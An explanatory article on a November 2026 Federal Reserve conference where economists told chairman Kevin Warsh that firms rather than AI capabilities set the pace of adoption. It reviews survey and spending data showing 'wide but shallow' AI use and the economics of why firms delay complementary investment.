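# Do firms or technology set the pace of AI adoption? What economists told Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh in November 2026

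## What did the economists tell Warsh, and why was the Fed asking?

On 16 November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, held a conference in San Francisco on how artificial intelligence (AI) is affecting productivity and jobs. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026), a trade-press report published the next day, gives the economists' message to the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, in its headline. In their view, how fast AI spreads through the economy depends more on businesses' decisions than on the abilities of AI systems. The summary under the headline describes AI use as "wide but shallow" and says white-collar workers may go through a "China shock", a reference to the American factory jobs that disappeared after imports from China surged in the 2000s.

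It matters a good deal to a central bank when AI starts to affect growth, prices and employment. If the economists are right, that depends less on the next model from OpenAI or Anthropic than on budgets, training and reorganisation inside ordinary companies.

### Why a central bank asks about AI

Congress has given the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, and the Fed pursues them mainly by setting short-term interest rates. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, which slows price rises but can cost jobs. AI affects both goals, and it can affect prices through both supply and demand. *Productivity and Employment*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, explains why this makes setting rates difficult. A technology that lets each worker produce more adds to supply, and a central bank should let the economy grow to match. Building the data centres that run the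 technology adds to demand straight away, which a central bank normally tries to restrain. If the Fed mistook growth in supply for growth in demand, it would raise rates when it should cut them. On the blog's reading of the data, AI has so far mostly added to demand, with AI-related investment contributing about one percentage point to economic growth by early 2026.

In *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, Rugaber (2026) reported for the Associated Press that inflation had picked up in October and that many members of the Fed's rate-setting committee had signalled support for further rate increases, possibly as early as December. Several blamed the data-centre boom for driving up demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. Warsh did not mention inflation in his remarks at the conference.

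Warsh had been chairman since May. He had been a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011 and had worked at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, according to Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*. He had also invested in AI firms, and sold those holdings under the Fed's ethics rules. At first he presented AI as having almost no downside, since it would raise productivity, reduce inflation and allow lower interest rates than would otherwise be needed. In *Fed's Warsh to take stock of AI revolution*, a Reuters preview of the conference, Saphir and Schneider (2026) describe his view as more nuanced since he took office. The first reason they give is the uncertain timing of the productivity gains. In a speech on 28 August, published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Warsh said it was "not obvious" where the returns on AI investment would land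 "or on what timescale".

The conference belonged to a larger review of how the Fed works. Warsh announced five task forces on 17 June, just after his first meeting as chairman, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). They cover the Fed's communications, its balance sheet (the bonds and other assets it holds), its data, its framework for understanding inflation, and productivity and jobs. In a press release of 9 July the Federal Reserve (2026) named the leaders. Three people lead the one on productivity and jobs:

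- Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz
- Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth and is on leave at the AI company Anthropic
- Asha Sharma, an executive vice president at Microsoft who runs its Xbox business

Their job is to work out how new "general-purpose technologies", including AI, are affecting the economy, so that the Fed can take this into account in its decisions. Warsh asks them to survey "the pace, the reach, [and] the economic impact" of such technologies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) page. The Central Banking headline is an answer to the first item, pace.

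All three leaders work for, or invest in, companies that develop AI, as CP24 (2026) pointed out when the Fed named them. They can only advise, and the Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. The committee consists of the Fed's governors and a rotating group of presidents of its regional banks. Fed-watchers took the task forces as a sign that Warsh wanted to persuade these colleagues rather than overrule them. He asked all five groups for recommendations by the end of 2026. In October he cautioned that some might miss the deadline, according to *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026), an Axios report from the conference.

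There is a decent argument for asking economists as well as engineers. Money and Banking cites a survey by Karger and colleagues, who asked economists between October 2025 and February 2026 to forecast growth under several assumptions about how capable AI would be by 2030. Disagreement about what given capabilities would do to the economy accounted for roughly 16 per cent of the variance in the growth forecasts, about 50 times as much as disagreement about the capabilities themselves. This favours studying firms over studying models, but it is limited evidence. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from neither source, and the economic effects of given capabilities depend on much besides the speed of adoption. The forecasts are also only economists' opinions, most of them given before the large advances of 2026.

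### The conference and its speakers

The event lasted a little over three hours. Attendance was by invitation, but anyone could watch the livestream. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) gives the agenda below, which followed opening remarks by Warsh. "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Fed's current term for AI.

| Session | Chair | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
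| At the Frontier: What Is the Pace and Scope of SI Adoption? | Kevin Warsh | Nikesh Arora (Palo Alto Networks, cybersecurity); Patrick Collison (Stripe, payments); Max Levchin (Affirm, consumer credit) |
| Reading the Signals: How Will SI Reshape the Economy? | Kevin Warsh | Nick Bloom (Stanford); Dan Huttenlocher (MIT); Jonathan Levin (president of Stanford); Cecilia Rouse (president of the Brookings Institution, a think tank) |
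| From Pilot to Practice: What Happens When Businesses Adopt SI? | Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed | Svenja Gudell (chief economist of the jobs site Indeed); Jim Liefer (Ambi Robotics); Michael Senske (Pearson Packaging Systems); Erik Wexler (Providence, a health system) |
| Where Do We Go from Here? | Kevin Warsh | Marc Andreessen; Gina Raimondo, former US commerce secretary |

Warsh disclosed in his opening remarks that Fed staff had begun to model several AI scenarios, which he called illustrative and not forecasts. EconoTimes, summarising Reuters, reported in *Warsh Says AI Could Lift U.S. Growth but Warns of Economic Risks* (2026) that he named magnitude, scope and timing as the open questions and argued that policymakers should prepare for AI's effects without trying to steer adoption. He also wanted to know what AI would do over the next six, 12 and 18 months, which are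 short horizons for a question about how companies reorganise themselves.

Central Banking attributes the view that firms set the pace to "economists", but names none of them in its headline or summary line. Warsh most likely heard it during "Reading the Signals", the panel he chaired. Three of its four panellists are economists: Bloom, who studies management and productivity, Levin and Rouse. The fourth, Huttenlocher, is a computer scientist. This is an inference from the agenda, and the view could also have come from Gudell, an economist whose panel dealt directly with what happens inside businesses that adopt AI. Jones sat in the audience and did not speak, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

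Other accounts of the day don't identify who made the headline claim or who used the phrases "wide but shallow" and "China shock". Brown quotes Andreessen and the executives, Rugaber covers Warsh's speech, and the EconoTimes summary names no panellist, though it repeats Reuters' judgement that much of the exchange was speculative. The San Francisco Fed posted a video without a transcript. The two short phrases are in quotation marks, but the headline "Firms, not tech, set pace" is not, and it may well be an editor's shortened version of a more careful statement.

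The panellists' remarks elsewhere don't fill the gap. Bloom, for example, had spoken at the same bank in March, in a talk published as Bloom (2026), *The Impact of AI on Productivity*. That helps to explain why he was invited, but it isn't evidence of what he told Warsh eight months later.

The closest statement from a named person comes from Stephanie Aliaga of the bank JPMorgan, who was not on the agenda. She said that businesses were adopting AI more slowly than the technology was advancing, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026), a summary of a CNBC report on the task force. Her claim is weaker than the headline, because firms might lag not by choice but because the technology still falls short in ways that matter to them. The San Francisco Fed (2026), which hosted the economists, had made a similar point in a February *Economic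 Letter*, describing commercial applications and wider adoption as critical steps toward productivity gains.

### What the words mean

Much of the argument depends on the difference between adoption and intensity of use, which people blur in everyday talk about "AI adoption". *Adoption* is a firm's or worker's decision to start using a technology, and statisticians usually measure it as the share of firms or workers that use it at all. *Intensity of use* is how much of the work in a firm or job people do with the technology.

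In an imaginary firm, 100 accountants each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all, and half of them use an AI system for two hours a week each. A survey of firms would count this one as an adopter, and a survey of workers would find adoption of 50 per cent. Yet the accountants use AI in only 100 of the 4,000 hours, an intensity of 2.5 per cent, so adoption is "wide but shallow". The shallowness matters for the Fed because even if AI doubled what the accountants produced in the hours when they used it, the firm's total output would rise by only 2.5 per cent.

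Official statistics also measure the two separately. The Census Bureau tracks adoption by asking businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. For intensity, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has estimated the share of working hours in which people use AI. *Diffusion* is the broader word for the spread of a technology through an economy over time, and it covers both adoption and intensity.

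*Capability* is what an AI system can do when someone sets it up and uses it well. The survey by Karger and colleagues set a strict standard, counting a capability only once a machine could do the work as cheaply and dependably as a person. By that standard, an AI system that drafts good contracts but needs a lawyer to check each line may not have the capability yet. If the standard is looser, the system has had the capability for some time, and the delay comes from the law firm. People who disagree about whether firms or technology set the pace are sometimes only disagreeing about which standard to use.

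*Productivity* can mean labour productivity, which is output per hour of work, or total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists use total factor productivity as a rough gauge of how well a firm or an economy combines labour and capital. Buying every accountant a faster computer can raise labour productivity without raising total factor productivity.

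A *general-purpose technology* is one that is widely used, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions. Electricity and computing are the standard examples. The Fed had already taken something of a position by calling AI a general-purpose technology in the task force's charge, since the term implies effects across the whole economy rather than in one industry.

Rugaber traces the term *SI* to an executive order in which President Donald Trump required federal agencies to say "super intelligence". In July the Fed still used "artificial intelligence" in its description of the task force. By November the San Francisco Fed had replaced that with "super intelligence (SI)" without changing the task. On the Fed's agenda, the term means AI of the kind that companies can buy now, although elsewhere it usually means a machine that far surpasses people at nearly everything.

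### Three ways to take the claim

"Firms, not tech, set pace" can mean at least three things, and they have different consequences. A little notation keeps them apart. Let *C* be the share of working hours in which AI could help if firms set it up well, and *R* the share for which firms have actually made themselves ready, by connecting their data, training their staff and changing how they work. Use cannot exceed either one, so at most it equals the smaller of the two:

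*use* = min(*C*, *R*)

On its own, the headline could mean that **technology does not matter** and use follows *R* whatever happens to *C*. Taken literally, this is hard to defend, because before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, hardly any company could have put a general-purpose chatbot to work in its offices, however keen its managers were. Probably none of the economists in San Francisco meant this.

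**Technology matters, but it is not the current bottleneck.** On this view, *R* is well below *C* today. A better model would raise *C* without increasing use, while a training programme or a cleaned-up customer database would increase use at once. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, use would keep growing until firms had caught up with what existing systems can do. This claim is about the present, and it may hold in some industries but not in others. An insurer may have more AI capability available than it can use, while a builder is still waiting for a robot that can hang a door.

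**Firms decide the timing, within limits that technology sets.** *C* is still the ceiling, but now *R* depends partly on *C*. Managers choose when to pay for the preparation, based on what they would get for it. A more reliable system makes the spending worthwhile sooner, and a system that can work with a company's messy files reduces how much preparation the company has to pay for. A new model can therefore speed up adoption even in a firm far below the ceiling. If so, the headline's contrast between firms and technology is somewhat misleading, because firms decide when to adopt, but improvements in the technology keep changing how much they would gain and how much they would have to spend.

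The Fed would watch different things in each case. If technology is merely not the bottleneck, its staff can pay little attention to model releases for now and follow business surveys and spending on training and software. If better technology also changes firms' decisions, slow adoption so far is a poor guide to the next 18 months. "Wide but shallow" use fits both cases, because both allow a large gap between what AI could do and what firms do with it. The Fed could tell them apart by checking whether firms' use of AI speeds up after a much better model comes out.

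## How widely and how deeply do American firms use AI?

The latest figures mostly support the description "wide but shallow", although only about a quarter of American firms say they use AI, and a very small number use it heavily. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0 per cent of businesses with employees said they used AI, according to Census Bureau results compiled in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by Kent Applied, a health-care consultancy. The share was higher among workers. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that 45 per cent used generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, for their jobs in May. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8 per cent of customers of Ramp, which supplies companies with payment cards and expense software, paid for AI in October. Yet the St. Louis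 Fed estimates that people used generative AI in only 6.3 per cent of working hours in the second quarter of 2026.

### What firms tell the Census Bureau

The Census Bureau divides the 1.2 million businesses in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey into six groups and questions one group every two weeks, so each business answers every 12 weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes the three versions of the AI question. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", so a factory that used AI only to write job advertisements could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "any of its business functions". Since 19 October 2026, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this is the new name for AI.

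Figures from before and after the 2025 change in wording are not directly comparable. Under the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. The broader question lifted it to about 18 per cent almost at once, as Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment*, so the near-doubling that winter mostly reflects the new question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* defends the change, arguing that AI in accounting or hiring counts as much as AI in production. It also reports that a Census economist opposed the change because the Bureau would lose its record of growth since 2023. The switch to "SI" seems to have mattered much less. The rate was 24.6 per cent in the last survey before it and 24.2 and 25.0 per cent in the two surveys after.

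The Bureau kept the same question for almost 11 months between those two changes, and in that time the rate rose from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent. In the winter survey, 22 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by late June 21.7 per cent were. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match between expected and actual use in the first half of 2025, under the old question. We would expect this match if firms plan adoption themselves and then carry out the plan, but any steady trend would also produce it.

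Large firms are well ahead. Willison's averages of the six surveys to 4 October 2026 give these rates:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

AI use varies more by industry than by firm size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives rates of AI use from the survey that closed on 3 May: 39.7 per cent in the information sector (which includes software and publishing), 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, and about 14 per cent in retail. The national rate was then 19.8 per cent. The rate in health care and social assistance had reached 25.3 per cent by 1 November.

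A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as Walmart. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the winter answers by employment, which raised the share using AI from 18 to 32 per cent. Among the firms that used AI, 57 per cent had it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau asked about, most often sales and marketing.

### What workers say

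The share of workers who say they use AI depends on the period the survey asks about. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) describes a household survey from March in which 55 per cent of workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. But 30 per cent of those workers had not used it in the previous week, and only 24 per cent had used it every day. So about 38 per cent of all workers had used AI in the previous week, and about 13 per cent had used it daily. The weekly figure is close to the 39.2 per cent that the St. Louis Fed reports for the second quarter, from a separate survey.

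*Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in October on a study by the polling company Gallup and two non-profit groups, which found a lower figure, with 28 per cent of employees saying they used AI at least weekly. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the question, because a person who used AI last week might not say they use it every week.

AI use is far above average in professional, scientific and technical services, which include law and consulting. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) series shows use there rising from 52.4 to 69.5 per cent of workers in the year to the second quarter of 2026. In administrative and support services, the share of hours in which workers used AI rose from 1.6 to 8.2 per cent in two quarters, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative Artificial Intelligence,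 Work Hours Assisted* (2026) series. A fivefold rise that fast is more likely to reflect a small sample than a real change in use, so the industry figures call for some caution.

Firm size explains only part of the gap between the share of firms using AI and the share of workers using it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) puts work use of generative AI at about 41 per cent of workers in November 2025. In the Census business survey from that winter, firms that said their workers used AI in their tasks accounted for 41 per cent of employment. Although the two figures match, they can both be right only if every worker in those firms used AI and nobody anywhere else did. The business survey leaves out government employees and self-employed people without staff, who may account for part of the discrepancy. The rest is probably use that the person filling in the Census form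 does not know about. Bonney and colleagues found firms where workers used AI although the firm had not formally adopted it.

### Which jobs and which tasks

An August 2026 paper by Bick and colleagues at the St. Louis Fed, Vanderbilt and Harvard gives the most detailed account so far of what people use AI for. They use the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64. It copies many questions from the government's main monthly household survey, so they can check and weight the answers against a much larger sample. The paper pools responses from nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

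A list of 2,000 tasks is too long to show every respondent, so the survey narrows it by occupation. Respondents type in their job title, and software matches it to an official occupation. They then see the ten most important tasks for that occupation, taken from O*NET, a database of jobs sponsored by the Labor Department. They tick the tasks they do, 4.7 on average, and those who use generative AI at work mark the ones it regularly helps them with.

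The answers yield two indexes. The occupation index is the share of workers in an occupation who use generative AI for their jobs at all. It ranges from 87.3 per cent for computer and information research scientists to 5.3 per cent for animal caretakers. The task index is the share of workers doing a particular task who use AI for it. It is highest for reading documents to gather technical information (61.3 per cent) and preparing research reports (60.7 per cent), and zero for driving trucks and collecting specimens from patients.

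The authors call the pattern "widespread but shallow":

| Share of workers using AI | Occupations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | more than 80% | more than 40% |
| Above 50% | about 40% | under 3% |
| Above 70% | about 16% | none |

Even in the occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

A task is "shallow" here if most of the people who do it don't use AI for it. Bick and colleagues count people, so someone who uses AI for one report a year and someone who uses it for every report could both count as users. The survey can therefore show that few workers use AI for a task, but the task index does not measure how many hours they spend using it.

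The authors give a simple formula for why this matters to output. If *ω* is a task's share of all work, *a* the share of workers who use AI for it, and *g* the proportional gain in productivity when they do, then the gain for the whole economy is the sum over all tasks of

*ω* × *a* × *g*

AI that makes people 50 per cent more productive at a task taking up 2 per cent of all work adds 1 per cent to output if everyone uses it and 0.4 per cent if two-fifths do. For more than 97 per cent of tasks, *a* is below one-half, so most of the potential gain from today's systems is still unused. This assumes that *g* is as large for people who have not adopted AI as for those who have, which is doubtful because the people with most to gain tend to start first.

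#### How well do exposure scores predict use?

Before anyone had data like these, researchers used *exposure scores* to estimate which jobs AI would affect. These scores rate how much AI could help with an occupation or task, based on what AI is able to do. They are an attempt to measure *C*, the work in which AI could help, and Bick and colleagues could compare them with actual use.

Most of the scores tested explain between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in use across occupations. (One from 2018, designed for machine learning in general, explains less than 1 per cent.) Across tasks, the range is 7 to 44 per cent. Scores that assume more capable AI explain more of the variation. So the technology has a good deal to do with where people use AI.

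A worker's exact occupation explains less than 18 per cent of the variation in AI use between individuals, and the best exposure scores explain about half of that. The task itself explains about 11 per cent of the variation in whether a given worker uses AI on a given task. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13 per cent, while allowing for each person's general tendency to use AI across tasks raises it to 44 per cent.

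This is perhaps the paper's best evidence for the economists' side. Two people who prepare research reports can buy much the same AI systems, so if only one uses them, the reason is probably something other than what AI can do in general. But the data don't show that the reason is the firm, because the survey can't distinguish whether people use AI because of their employer's rules and training or their own curiosity. A task such as "prepare research reports" also covers very different reports, and AI may be good at only some of them.

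When the paper uses one of the scores to predict a rate for each occupation, some predictions miss badly, but these misses are less solid evidence than they look. Medical secretaries came in at 16.8 per cent against a prediction of 61 per cent, and customer service representatives at 30.1 against 61. The paper suggests this is because both jobs involve confidential records or fixed procedures. Other occupations came in well above their predictions, including special education teachers, at 70.9 per cent against 38.6, and construction equipment operators, at 60.7 against 19.5. The figure for equipment operators is hard to believe. The paper includes occupations with as few as 20 responses, and with 20 responses a rate near one-half has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The largest misses will therefore tend to include occupations where the sample was odd. The results for clerical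 jobs are more convincing because so many of these jobs fall below their predictions.

The exposure scores in the comparison may also be out of date, since they were made with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Bick and colleagues note that newer models rate the same tasks quite differently. Some of the gap between exposure and use may therefore be an error in the estimate of what AI can do.

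#### Does use spread from one task to another?

Learning may explain part of the difference between people. Among workers who use AI, those who had already started six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. The early starters may simply be keener, so the researchers also looked at how commonly other people use AI for each worker's other tasks. Workers whose other tasks suit AI are more likely to use it for the task in question. A 10-point rise in use across the other tasks is associated with a rise of 5 to 7 points. The same approach suggests that using AI at work leads people to use it at home.

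This is a sensible way to isolate learning, but it works only if keen users don't tend to choose work that suits AI within a broad group such as "business and finance". A close check isn't possible, because people's tasks within a narrowly defined occupation are too similar to compare. If the paper is right, use will keep deepening for a while even without better models.

### What firms pay for

Payments for AI are harder to misreport than use of it. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) explains that Ramp estimates adoption from its customers' spending on the services of AI companies. Any payment in a month makes a firm an adopter, and the sample has more than 85,000 businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Ramp's rate is more than twice the Census figure, largely because a single subscription for one employee is enough to count and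 because companies that run their expenses through a software firm are probably more inclined than most to use software.

Still, industries rank in a familiar order. Adoption is highest in information, with finance and insurance close behind, followed by manufacturing, retail, health care, construction, and hotels and restaurants. Adoption has grown fastest among medium-sized and large companies.

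The payment data are most useful for showing how much the depth of AI use varies between firms. Kharazian reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October. The figure was $801 for the top 10 per cent of firms and $10,200 for the top 1 per cent. That top 1 per cent supplies 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from all the firms in the data, and consists largely of venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The typical firm's use is shallow, but an average over all firms hides a few hundred that have put AI at the centre of their work.

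### What the chat logs add

AI companies can observe what people do with their products, which researchers can't do with a survey. In June Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, described OpenAI's method at an event that the San Francisco Fed published as *The Economic Value of AI at Work and at Home* (2026). A language model sorts users' messages into categories, so researchers don't have to read them. By this measure, about 30 per cent of consumer use of ChatGPT in 2025 was for work. That figure leaves out companies' own accounts, so it understates how much ChatGPT is used for work. Microsoft's researchers used a similar method in *Working with AI* (2025) on 200,000 conversations from January to September 2024.

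Chat logs can't be used to calculate an adoption rate because they contain no data on people who don't use the product. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and found that logs are also a poor guide to which tasks AI helps with. A task's share of chats depends on how common the task is, how many people use AI for it, and how many chats it takes. A programmer who goes back and forth 40 times over one bug can count 40 times as much as a manager who asks for one summary.

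Sorting chats into tasks also causes errors. In OpenAI's February 2026 data, the largest category is "Edit written materials or documents", with about 15 per cent of messages, but only 2.4 per cent of workers have an occupation that includes this task in O*NET. A lawyer who asks for help with a contract is drafting a legal document, but the classifier usually has no information about the user's occupation and puts the chat under editing. As a result, the ten largest tasks make up 46 to 61 per cent of use in the logs, against 22 per cent in the survey. The logs also differ from one another, and the highest correlation between any two is 0.38. They can still show that people write a great deal with AI, but they are weak evidence for ranking occupations by AI use, as several researchers have done.

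### From firms to hours

The imaginary accountants all worked for one firm. In a whole economy, many firms don't use AI at all, which dilutes its use further. Suppose, in another invented example, that 20 per cent of firms use AI, that 30 per cent of the workers in those firms use it, and that these workers use it for 10 per cent of their hours. If firms are all the same size and nobody uses AI elsewhere, the share of all working hours is

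0.20 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.006

or 0.6 per cent. Doubling any one of the three numbers doubles the result, so the number of firms is no more important than the other two.

Use in the real economy is about ten times deeper than that. Generative AI is used in 6.3 per cent of working hours, and 39.2 per cent of workers used it in the past week, so the average user spends about 16 per cent of their hours with it, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. These figures rely on people's memory of their hours, which is not very reliable. Some groups also report much less use than the average user, such as the executives in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), who average 1.5 hours a week. Even so, 94 per cent of working hours involve no generative AI, which fits the judgement of the Fed's own staff in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues,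 2026) that most firms use AI "not … very intensively or at all".

### What nobody is counting well

Managers miss unofficial AI use, and workers may not count some of their own, because a good deal of AI now comes inside other software, such as an email program that suggests replies. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. Ramp's figures also leave out this built-in AI, since the payment goes to the email company, as well as free tools. These omissions make AI use look narrower than it is. They probably affect estimates of depth less, because people seldom build their working day around suggested replies.

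Agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs on their own, could be a larger omission. If an agent processes invoices all night, no person has spent an hour using AI, so the share of assisted hours doesn't change. Adoption and assisted hours could both stay flat while agents did more and more of the work.

Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for autonomous AI agents in Ramp's records of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and bill for use. Agents that worked around the clock would use about 14 per cent of the week's tokens on Sunday, the same as on any other day. The actual Sunday share fell from 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, almost exactly the Sunday share of ordinary card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

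This test is strong evidence against the idea that firms already run on unattended AI, but weaker evidence about agents in general. An employee might start an agent on Tuesday morning and have it finish two days' work by the afternoon, which would look like ordinary office use. An agent that answers customers would also have little to do on Sunday if few customers got in touch that day. And although Sunday's share of use has fallen, total use has grown so quickly that Sunday use has probably grown as well.

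### Is use deepening faster than it spreads?

Whether AI use has deepened faster than it has spread depends on whether one measures people's time or computing. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used AI in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 per cent, an increase of 39 per cent. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours spent using AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent, an increase of 54 per cent. Intensity across the whole workforce therefore rose faster than adoption, but most of the increase came from new users. On these figures, hours per user rose by only about a tenth, and Bick and colleagues describe weekly hours among people who use AI at work as flat.

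Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of firms using it. Payments through Stripe to AI businesses rose by 103 per cent in the year to 8 November 2026, according to Tedeschi's *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (2026), though that figure covers the whole world and includes consumers. The gap between heavy and light users has not closed. In July the top 1 per cent of firms on Ramp spent $7,400 per employee, more than 600 times as much as the typical firm, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). By October their spending had risen by more than a third, and the ratio was still about 600.

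Growth in AI spending shows signs of slowing. Stripe's index grew at an annual rate of about 80 per cent in the latest 13 weeks, down from 140 per cent a few months before. On Ramp, total AI spending rose by only 1.65 per cent in October, about as fast as the number of customers paying for AI. But Kharazian found that the average price of a token fell by 21 per cent in a month. Spending on tokens still rose slightly, so firms must have used about 28 per cent more of them.

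The heaviest users are therefore getting far more computing for each dollar, while the typical worker who uses AI spends about as much time on it as a year earlier. The surveys that measure workers' hours on AI run only through the second quarter, so they don't yet cover any effect of this autumn's cheaper tokens on those hours.

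## Why would a firm wait to use a technology that works?

Any company can buy the AI systems that the heaviest users buy, yet the typical firm spends a tiny fraction as much per employee. A subscription is usually a small part of what a firm must spend before AI pays off. Economists who study how technologies spread have long explained such gaps between firms by noting that it can make sense to delay the rest of the spending, even when the whole project would be profitable today.

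### What a firm pays for besides the AI

Economists use the term *complementary investment* for the data, software, training and redesigned work that a firm needs before a new technology pays off. An insurance company that wants AI to handle claims has to give it access to the claims records, which may be in four databases that don't match. It also has to decide which claims a person must still check. The claims handlers have to learn to spot the AI's mistakes, and their managers need a new way to judge the handlers' work. The company pays for most of this before AI speeds up any claims.

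Redesigning the work is often the hardest part of adopting AI, but speeding up one step does little if the others stay the same. Suppose an employee takes two hours to write up a decision and the file then waits three days for a supervisor's signature. AI that cuts the writing to ten minutes still leaves the customer waiting three days, unless the company also changes who may sign. Kristina McElheran, a University of Toronto professor who studies AI in American factories, said in MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* that "AI isn't plug-and-play." In another MIT Sloan article, she said that when a firm changes one part of a system and leaves the rest alone, "things start to come unglued."

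Some managers are better placed to do this than others. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants, of which 22.8 per cent used any AI in 2021. A plant's size and the way it managed production predicted whether it used AI, but its past productivity did not. A companion paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found that plants that closely tracked targets and performance figures used more AI, while plants that tied pay and promotion to results used less. These are correlations, but they suggest that a well-run firm isn't automatically ready for AI.

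A shortage of AI skills seems to matter less than one might expect. Plants whose managers did not complain of a lack of AI expertise used only about 8 per cent more AI than otherwise similar plants whose managers did.

Legal and security risks can make a project less valuable even if nothing goes wrong. If AI leaks a customer's medical records or wrongly rejects a claim, the insurer is responsible. Suppose a project would bring in $2 million a year but has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $50 million loss from a leak or a lawsuit. The expected loss is $1 million a year, which halves the benefit, and a cautious board might give the risk more weight than that.

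### Which obstacles do firms name?

McElheran and colleagues also report what plant managers said was preventing or delaying their use of AI in 2021:

| Obstacle | Share of plant managers |
|---|---|
| Cost | 43% |
| Difficulty finding a use for AI | 28% |
| Level of AI expertise at the plant | 12% |
| Employees' attitudes | 9% |
| Uncertainty about regulation or industry standards | 1% |

Cost comes first, as one would expect if complementary investment is the main obstacle. The second answer, that managers can't find a use for AI, is harder to interpret. They may not have looked very hard, or the AI of 2021 may have had little to offer their plants, in which case the technology was the problem. The figure for regulation is surprisingly low given Marc Andreessen's warning at the Fed conference, reported by Brown, that regulation could limit AI's economic impact. But regulation may matter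 more outside manufacturing, because factories hold fewer confidential records than banks or hospitals, and some other industries have rules that restrict AI directly.

The survey also predates ChatGPT. AI in a factory then meant things like cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will break down. A firm can try generative AI for the price of a subscription, so cost may well rank lower today.

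More recent evidence is less detailed. In a speech on 17 February, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr cited a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that most businesses using AI were still experimenting or running pilots (Federal Reserve, 2026). Some had abandoned their trials. Barr expected effective use to require retraining, new management practices and expensive experimentation. The McKinsey finding fits that view, but a pilot can also stall because the AI isn't good enough.

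### Why postpone a profitable project?

A firm with the money, the skills and a clear use for AI may still do better by waiting. Suppose adopting AI now costs $10 million and brings in $2 million a year for ever, starting a year after the firm pays. The firm discounts the future at 10 per cent, so it treats $1.10 next year as worth $1 today. At that rate, this income is worth $2 million ÷ 0.10 = $20 million today, so the project is worth $10 million after the cost of adoption.

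Now suppose the same project will cost only $7 million next year, because the software will be easier to install. If the firm waits, the project will be worth 20 − 7 = $13 million a year from now, or about $11.8 million today. Adopting now would make money, but waiting would make about $1.8 million more.

The reasoning works for any numbers. A firm that waits a year loses one year's benefit, *B*. In exchange it pays next year's cost, *I*₁, instead of today's, *I*₀, and it keeps its money for another year at a return of *r*. So it should wait if

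*B* < (*I*₀ − *I*₁) + *r* × *I*₀

In the example, the firm gives up $2 million by waiting but gains $3 million from the lower cost and $1 million from keeping its money. Waiting would have been worthwhile if the cost had fallen by any amount over $1 million.

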